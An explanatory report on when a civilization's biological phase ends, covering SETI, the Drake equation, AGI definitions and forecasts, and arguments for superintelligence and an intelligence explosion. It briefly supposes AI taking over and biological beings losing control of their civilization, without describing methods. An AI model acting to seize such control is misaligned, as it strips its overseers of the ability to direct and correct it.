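# When does the biological phase of a civilization end? Human-level AI, superintelligence, loss of control and replacement as end points

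## Why the argument for machine aliens needs an end point

Some astronomers and philosophers argue that intelligent aliens, if they exist, are mostly machines. Their reasoning, which this report calls the short-window argument, is that a species that invents radio builds thinking machines within a few centuries, and those machines last for millions or even billions of years, so any aliens we detect with telescopes will probably be machines. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, finds an early form of the argument in a 1966 book by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, is one of its most persistent advocates.

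The window is the civilization's biological phase, which runs from its first detectable technology, here radio, until it becomes postbiological, meaning that its intelligence is mostly artificial. The end point is unclear because at least four different events could mark it. These events could be far apart in time, and some may never happen.

### Listening for other civilizations

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for technosignatures, signs of technology that an observer could detect from another star system. Most searches use radio telescopes. Frank Drake's pioneering search, Project Ozma, lasted several weeks in 1960. Searchers today look mainly for narrowband signals, only a few hertz wide, because natural sources emit radio waves over a broad range of frequencies and transmitters often do not. They also look for a slow drift in the frequency received on Earth,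 which the rotation and orbit of the transmitter's planet would cause.

Nobody knows which frequency to try. Zuckerman (2026) calculates in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* that a receiver with a bandwidth of 3 hertz would have to be tuned to a billion different frequencies to cover 3 gigahertz, so searchers build equipment that monitors huge numbers of channels at once.

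Breakthrough Listen, the most ambitious search programme to date, detected no aliens in ten years with a budget of 100 million dollars (Supercluster, *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?*). In September 2026, Starr reported that there was still no concrete sign of life or technology beyond Earth (*Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*). These results are weak evidence that no aliens exist, because by Zuckerman's count radio searches have observed only a modest percentage of the few hundred thousand nearby stars that matter most.

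The Fermi paradox is that a civilization with interstellar travel could have colonized the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age, yet Earth shows no trace of visitors. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950, but *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) shows that the inference that no one else exists comes from Michael Hart, who published it in 1975.

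### The Drake equation and L

Drake wrote his equation in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting on whether listening was worthwhile. It estimates N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way whose signals someone could detect now:

$$N = R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L$$

The first factor is the number of suitable stars that form each year. The next five are the fraction of those stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each system, and then the fractions of such planets on which life, intelligence and detectable technology appear. L is the average number of years for which a civilization can be detected.

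Drake compared the calculation to counting the students at a university, as the SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* page explains. The number of undergraduates equals the number of freshmen who enter each year multiplied by the four years they stay. Similarly, the first six factors give the number of new civilizations each year, and L is how long each one stays detectable. The people at the 1961 meeting guessed that about one new civilization appears each year, which makes N roughly equal to L. Drake later favoured 10,000 years for L, which gives 10,000 civilizations. We have little evidence to check that estimate. Humanity has transmitted widely, at powers that another solar system might notice, for less than a century or so, which gives only a minimum value of L for one civilization.

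L counts years on the air, whoever does the transmitting. If machines take over from their makers and keep sending signals, the civilization's L goes on growing. It can therefore help to split the term in two:

$$L = B + M$$

B is the length of the biological phase, and M is how long the civilization's machines remain detectable afterwards. The short-window argument amounts to the claim that B is very short and M is very long.

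### The argument in four steps

1. Radio makes a civilization detectable. Until it has radio, the usual SETI methods cannot find it.
2. Thinking machines follow within centuries. Shostak takes Earth as the model: people had radio by about 1900 and computers by 1945, and he expects true artificial intelligence to arrive soon enough on any reasonable guess.
3. Machines last far longer than the beings who built them. Dick argues that they could repair and upgrade themselves and would tolerate vacuum, radiation and extremes of temperature. They would not need a planet. He also estimates that intelligence could have arisen in our Galaxy four to five billion years ago, so there has been plenty of time for old machines to accumulate.
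4. A civilization caught at a random moment is therefore probably a machine one.

The last step is about sampling, and it is sound if the earlier ones are. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, give the mathematics for whole civilizations. Suppose that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, so that short-lived civilizations are common and long-lived ones rare. The chance of catching a civilization while it exists is proportional to its lifetime L, so each lifetime has to be weighted by L. The density of lifetimes among detected civilizations then becomes

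$$\frac{L}{\tau^2}\,e^{-L/\tau}$$

and its mean is 2τ, twice the mean for all civilizations. Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest. Trees that reach a thousand years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow there, and still make up 10% of those standing on the day you visit. The short-window argument applies the same weighting inside a single civilization's history: a phase that fills a thousandth of the detectable time gets about a thousandth of the random glimpses.

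Step 3 is shakier than it looks, because lasting a long time and being detectable for a long time are different things. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, models a civilization whose technology grows exponentially at a rate α, and assumes that human instruments can detect only a band of technology levels, from K<sub>min</sub> to K<sub>max</sub>. Below the band the signals are too faint; above it they rely on physics that people do not know. The civilization is then visible for

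$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{max}}{K_{min}}\right)$$

If the top of the band is a million times the bottom, technology crosses it in about 20 doublings. Technology that doubles every 25 years therefore stays visible for about 500 years, and technology that doubles every five years for about 100. Garrett expects postbiological civilizations to double their technology in less than a year, so they would stay visible for about 20 years or less. M could then be shorter than B even if the machines survive for a billion years, in which case a randomly detected civilization would more likely be biological. Garrett's model is deliberately simple, and he lists exceptions, such as beacons built to run for millennia and engineering works so large that they outlive their builders. Still, the argument for machine aliens requires the machines to stay detectable as well as survive.

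### An interval needs two dates

Step 2 states a length of time, "within centuries", and nobody can measure a length of time without a date at each end.

The opening date is not obvious. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) credits Guglielmo Marconi with the first radio message, in 1895, but a signal that could cross a room or a bay may have been too weak to detect from another star. The paper calculates how far away today's best instruments could detect today's transmitters. They could detect a powerful planetary radar from 12,000 light-years away, but the combined leakage of the world's mobile-phone networks from only 4 light-years, just short of the nearest star. Garrett dates Earth's era of strong broadcast transmitters from roughly 1930, so that year would also be a reasonable choice. Dick starts his count with the electronic computer age because it began at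 almost the same time as radio communication. If changes to the atmosphere count as technosignatures, the date could be much earlier, since early farming may have altered carbon dioxide and methane levels six or seven thousand years ago, although researchers still debate the human contribution.

This section takes 1900 as the start of the biological phase. The year is a convention, based on the rough dates that Shostak gives in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*: "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers". Researchers in the field also commonly measure a civilization's age from its first use of radio, as *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) does.

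Little hangs on the choice when the aim is to compare end points. Write s for the start and e₁ and e₂ for two possible ends. The two versions of the biological phase last e₁ − s and e₂ − s years, and the difference between them is

$$(e_2 - s) - (e_1 - s) = e_2 - e_1$$

The choice of start date doesn't affect how many years longer the biological phase lasts with one end point than with another, but it does affect how many times longer. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that one end point falls in 2050 and another in 2250. Counting from 1900, the phase lasts 150 or 350 years. Counting from 1945, it lasts 105 or 305. The difference is 200 years in both cases, but the longer phase is 2.3 times the shorter one with the first start date and 2.9 times with the second.

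The literature defines the closing date only loosely. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), Shostak calls the event the development of "synthetic intelligence". Elsewhere he calls it the invention of a species' "successors", which could easily come later. Wall reports in *Electronic E.T.* that Shostak said artificial intelligence might take until 2100, 2150 or 2250 and that it makes no difference which. Counted from 1900, those dates give a biological phase of 200, 250 or 350 years, all very short compared with a machine phase of a million years.

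This is a fair reply to anyone who doubts the forecast, but it covers only uncertainty about when a thinking machine will be invented. Shostak varies the date but keeps the same event. If the event is instead the disappearance of the last biological mind, nothing in the history of radio and computers suggests that it must happen within a few centuries, or at all.

### Four events that could close the phase

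Four candidates cover most of what people seem to have in mind:

- **Human-level AI**, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, arrives when AI matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence** arrives when AI greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Loss of biological control** is the point after which biological beings can no longer steer their civilization or regain the power to do so.
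- **Full replacement** is the state in which no biological minds remain, and any surviving minds run on another substrate, such as computer chips instead of neurons.

The end of horse transport is similarly hard to date. One could pick the first car, the first car that outran a horse, the day horses lost their priority on the road, or the retirement of the last working horse, and these dates are far apart. Early steam engines were slower than horses, and even after machines became faster, horses remained useful for some time because they were more flexible, according to an online exhibit from Villanova University. In the United States, the number of working horses was still rising when the first cars appeared. It peaked at about 26 million in 1910, according to Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That*. The retirement of the last working horse is even harder to date, because horses still pull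 ploughs and carry police officers. New York City's fire horses had a formal final run, described in a Microsoft blog post, but it marked the end of horse use in only one trade in one city.

A historian who says that the age of the horse ended "soon after the invention of the car" may be right by one of these standards and badly wrong by another. The comparison is imperfect because horses never decided where the traffic went, so they lost no power when cars replaced them. A civilization's founders do have power over its direction, and they might keep it.

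Zuckerman sketches three paths for a species that builds AI. The AI may remain a helper under the biological species' control, the two may develop side by side with the interests of both still counting, or the AI may take over and leave biology insignificant. A civilization on the helper path might build AI as capable as its makers and then keep control of it for a million years. Its biological phase would have ended near the start of that period if human-level AI is the end point, but would still be going on if the end point is loss of control.

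## The arrival of human-level AI

Defining human-level AI as AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks doesn't specify which tasks count or which people it has to match. Researchers have answered these questions differently, so this end point covers several thresholds. A machine might have to pass as human in conversation, match an educated adult on a profile of mental abilities, beat professionals at every non-physical job, do every task better and more cheaply than people, or be able to take over every occupation. Decades could separate the first of these thresholds from the last.

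### Published definitions

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related ideas. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge has to tell from an exchange of text messages whether a person or a machine is writing. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in its full form in 1997, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen,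 which would require a robot body.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Most of the older definitions correspond roughly to Competent AGI, while OpenAI's is closer to Virtuoso. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging", one level below Competent.

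Under this scheme, a system counts as AGI once it demonstrates the required abilities, even if nobody deploys it. Morris and colleagues also leave consciousness out of the definition, because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. A civilization could therefore reach AGI with one machine in one laboratory, without knowing whether that machine is conscious.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for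 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both models' scores varied widely between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and retain what was learned. A model with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% and still not be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so the score is not meant to predict how many jobs machines could take.

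*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 paper whose corresponding author is a Google researcher, takes a similar approach, with a cognitive taxonomy that lists the aspects of human cognition an AGI should match. A profile of abilities is much more precise than "as smart as a person", though it can still leave gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the educated-adult definition has a clear comparison group and well-tested measures but doesn't settle whether answering when prompted is enough to count as AGI.

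These thresholds have no fixed order. A machine that can do paid work as a programmer might fail the educated-adult test because it cannot remember a film it watched last week, and one that passes the test might be too expensive to replace any workers.

### Two survey dates, 69 years apart

The best-known forecasts use thresholds based on work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey answered in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Two of the questions, answered by different numbers of respondents, were about when machines would outperform people at everything.

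Some 1,714 people gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, with 774 respondents, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts were:

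| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap at 50% is hard to explain. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. If anything, machines should be able to do every occupation first, because people also do many tasks that are not part of any job. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

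Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but the questions differed in ways that could matter. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also had to consider four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Considering hard cases first may have made full automation seem further away.

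In the survey's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest two ways that respondents may have misread the questions. They may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they may have dated the adoption of the machines instead of their feasibility. The jobs that respondents named as likely to be automated last give little support to the first explanation. Computer and mathematical work was named most often, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and no mainly manual category was in the top five. Still, someone who named mathematics as the last job to be automated might also think that plumbing will take a long time.

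The shape of the forecasts probably exaggerates the disagreement as well. The two forecasts are only ten years apart at the 10% mark. The chance of automating every occupation takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, so ten points of extra doubt push the median back by about 20 years. The forecast for tasks rises from 10% to 50% in 20 years, or two points a year, so the same doubt would push its median back by only about five years.

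Another experiment in the survey tested the effect of wording. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed years and estimated the probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. This doesn't explain the 69 years, because both questions came in both versions, but wording alone can move a date from this survey by 17 years.

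Both forecasts are now three years old. The one for every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI appears to have since progressed faster in mathematics than the respondents expected. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One of its internal models had generated the proof and another had formalized and verified it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). This suggests that the respondents underestimated how quickly machines would improve at abstract work, but it is little evidence of when a machine will be able to wire a house,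 a milestone they expected to be 17 years away.

### The 2026 panel

A more recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

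1. It outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier, and the superforecasters gave a median year of 2047.

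The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if the event happens this century, which has a probability of 0.8. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so the date moves from 2050 to about 2057, roughly seven years later. The calculation is rough because it treats the median answers to two questions as if they came from one person.

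This threshold is in several respects easier to meet than the one in the 2023 survey. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks, and can be met even if the machine costs more than the worker. The panel's dates are still around 2047 or later, although the easier threshold and two and a half years of rapid progress might suggest much earlier dates. This could be partly because different people answered, and partly because the event requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which may happen years after it is built.

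The panel may also have been too cautious about the near future. In the same round, experts predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. Forecasting Research notes that this was within the range of the panel's predictions with more than seven months of the year left.

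### Whether it has already arrived

Some researchers think all of these forecasts are wrong to place artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the future. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning when large language models, programs trained to predict text, learned to use it. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is what makes a system AGI. They said the first language models were general, though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to be reliable, because generality isn't yet worth much in a system that can attempt any piece of mathematics but often gets it wrong.

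A fuller argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026, in a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they set out three tiers of evidence. The first is holding an adequate conversation. The second is winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is making revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human ever does. Chen and colleagues hold that current models meet the first two and that this is already more than we ask of each other. An experiment in March 2025 supports their claim about the first tier. Judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

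Much of their argument is about what general intelligence doesn't require. It doesn't have to be perfect, since people also misremember and make mistakes. It doesn't need a body, and they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. It also doesn't need goals of its own, and they compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

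Several critics object to any inference from behaviour to intelligence. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the old counterexample of a gigantic look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible input. It would converse flawlessly without understanding anything. He argues that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are built as we are, and we know that computers are not. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) similarly argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do without assuming that they understand.

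Some experimental evidence also supports this side. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but people lowered their confidence when the evidence was thin, while the models' confidence tended to stay high even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. If people and models reach the same ratings in different ways, they can still disagree on cases that are new to both.

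How much this matters depends on how the end point is used. If it marks when machines can run a civilization's transmitters, design its telescopes and do its science, the look-up table would do as well as a mind, if anyone could build it. If it is used to argue that most surviving alien *minds* are machines, the machines need more than ability, and an AGI as Morris and colleagues define it might not count.

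Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They discount AI's mathematical results at the time, including solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems, as fast recombination of known techniques on questions that were sometimes merely obscure. The Navier–Stokes problem is not obscure, since it is among the most famous in mathematics, but even an AI solution to it would not answer their objections about goals and supervision.

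The argument intensified again on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a test or a definition. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this reply as a sign that the term has become marketing.

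The best evidence for Astra was its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median human. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the number of actions as a measure of how much experience a player needs in order to learn, and critics had long expected machines to need more than people do. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, also with a non-standard setup.

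Even the organization that runs the puzzles did not call Astra AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) that the puzzles measure only one part of intelligence. He was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

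OpenAI reported that the model Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI can operate a computer. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough sign that Astra is weaker at everyday computer work than at mathematics.

AGI Society, which lists these scores, also notes that a stronger internal model generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra's part was to formalize and verify it. The abilities that people cite as proof of AGI may therefore belong to several different systems. This is a fair objection to calling Astra an AGI, but it matters less for dating the end of a civilization's biological phase, because a civilization can use all of its machines at once.

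So the answer depends on the threshold. Machines have passed as human in conversation since at least 2025. They do not yet beat strong professionals at every non-physical job, let alone at every job. The educated-adult test is harder to judge, because GPT-5, which scored 57%, is a 2025 model, and later models are much better at some of the abilities tested.

### The case for and against this end point

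Human-level AI is the easiest of the four end points to date. Researchers can compare an existing machine with a written standard, and forecasters have supplied years for several of the standards that no machine has met. The dates disagree, but for the short-window argument they disagree by very little. Counted from 1900, the biological phase comes out as follows:

| Threshold | Date | Length of the phase |
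|---|---|---|
| Passing as human in conversation | 2025 | 125 years |
| Beating strong professionals at every non-physical job | 2047 or 2050, if this century | 147 or 150 years |
| Doing every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (forecast from 2023) | 147 years |
| Being able to take over every occupation | 2116 (forecast from 2023) | 216 years |

The shortest and longest differ by 91 years, and even 2116 is well within the range of dates that Shostak was happy to allow.

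The problem with using human-level AI as the end point is that biological minds remain after it arrives. If Brockman is right that AGI arrived with Astra, the biological phase ended on 3 September 2026, yet people still ran every government and every radio telescope the next day. Goertzel, who helped to popularize the idea of AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. A civilization in that position has gained a new kind of worker, but it would be odd to call it postbiological while most of its intelligence is still biological.

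The arguments for an early date make this problem worse. Chen and colleagues can say that AGI is already here partly because they don't require it to have goals of its own. But if an AI only answers questions, the civilization's biological members still decide what to ask it. AI can reach a lower threshold sooner, but less has to change in the civilization when it does.

Raising the threshold only partly solves the problem. Even the forecast for every occupation is about what machines *could* do, so they might reach that threshold while biological workers still held most of the jobs. OpenAI's charter comes closer to describing a real handover because, as Morris and colleagues observe, measuring AGI by economic value implies that somebody has put the machines to work. But under that definition, laws, ethics and social habits can delay the date indefinitely, and a laboratory test can't show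 whether it has arrived.

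## The arrival of superintelligence

Human-level AI would still leave its makers with plenty to do. Superintelligence is a stronger candidate for the end of the biological phase, because a civilization's most capable minds would then be artificial, even if most of its minds were not. Its arrival is also harder to date, because there is no existing superintelligence to compare a machine with and the date depends on how quickly AI can improve AI.

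### Definitions

As the philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity* (2010), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

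In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the smartest people in almost every field, including scientific work, wisdom and social ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. The three forms are hard to compare on one scale. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the book's chapter about these forms, ten people working in parallel may finish a task only a bit sooner than one, and it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a given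 factor.

The most exact definition comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a numerical forecast of AI progress. An AI is superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The unit is the standard deviation. If s is the number of standard deviations by which someone exceeds the median, the threshold is

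$$s_{AI} - s_{best} = 2\,(s_{best} - s_{median})$$

The median is zero by definition, so the AI has to be three times as far above it as the best human. Suppose the best human at some task is one in a million, about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence would have to be about 14.25 standard deviations above it. Fewer than one person in 10<sup>45</sup> would reach that level if the normal curve held that far out. Nobody can calibrate a test on people that rare, so the definition, though mathematically exact, would take a lot of judgement to apply.

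Thresholds for superintelligence differ widely. Chalmers reserves the word for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Under the Google DeepMind levels described earlier, a system only has to outperform every human.

### Hard cases

A system that is far better than any mathematician at mathematics but ordinary at everything else isn't a superintelligence under any of these definitions, since they all cover nearly the whole range of mental work. It might still lead to one. Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion doesn't require general intelligence, only an ability, such as programming, that lets a system with more of it build systems with even more. For mathematics to work the same way, systems that are better at mathematics would have to be better at building mathematical systems, and the gains would have to carry over to other abilities,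 such as diplomacy or engineering.

Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, although a large company can do things that no individual can, such as design an airliner. Nobody can hold a conversation at normal speed with a whole company, and the reading-group post describes companies, governments and academic fields as slow-moving relative to their components. Large companies are also older than radio, so if they counted, the biological phase would have ended before the invention of radio, which is taken as its start. A company staffed entirely by AIs, each about as good as a competent employee, is harder to classify. It might qualify as a collective superintelligence if it far outperformed any existing organization, although none of its members would be superintelligent.

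An AI might also outperform every individual human at everything but not humanity working together. Such an AI could meet the definitions of Good, Chalmers and the AI Futures Project, which all compare the machine with individuals. It would not be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because his comparison includes existing organizations. This kind of superintelligence is a weak end point, because humans who can still outthink their machines by cooperating have not obviously lost their leading role.

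Much of the effect of superintelligence would depend on how many copies could run at once. The AI Futures Project defines a milestone just below superintelligence, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to automate a tenth of those jobs at any one time, using half of the country's AI computing power. AI could therefore match or surpass the best human experts while, for a time, only a limited number of copies could run.

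Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not specify a substrate, so it would cover one made of cultured brain tissue. A species that engineered such brains would still be biological, so only an artificial superintelligence can end the biological phase. Chalmers draws a similar line for enhanced people, counting a brain with computer implants as artificial if the implants are part of how it thinks. He also suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, since living tissue probably limits how fast a mind can run.

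### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers sets out the reasoning from human-level AI to superintelligence in a way that makes it easy to see where a critic can object. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
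3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, so it also means roughly within centuries. Chalmers chose these spans to be conservative, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He had reason to be careful, since Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

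Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supports premise 1 in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers made the argument from evolution secondary. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had objected that human-level intelligence might be an extraordinary fluke. Only intelligent creatures can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, so our existence is poor evidence that it is easy to produce.

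Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond some point making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. A civilization that reached human-level AI by simulating brains might therefore wait longer for AI+ than one that used machine learning.

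Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But the returns might diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to a total of only about 21%, however many generations follow.

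The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this objection to the original paper. Chalmers replied that the argument already stipulates a minimum size for each step, so a critic has to attack the proportionality thesis itself. He defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed by a fairly small amount, he says, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This single case is within the human range, so it tells us little about minds well beyond it.

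Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But he thinks the most likely reason it would not happen is that people, or the machines themselves, choose not to continue.

### How takeoff models work

Forecasters now try to put numbers on these steps. The AI Futures model follows AI development at a leading company through three stages:

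1. **Automated coding.** AI becomes able to replace the company's entire coding staff.
2. **Automated research judgement.** AI learns to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. The modellers call this skill "research taste".
3. **Self-improvement.** AI does all the research on AI, and the resulting systems do the next round of research.

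Coding comes first, but by itself it can speed up research only so much, because a company has limited computing power for experiments and even programmers who work instantly have to wait for results. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, estimates in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that in the model even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only about 15 times. Better judgement can help more, because a researcher whose judgement is five times better, on the model's scale, gets five times as much value from the same experiments.

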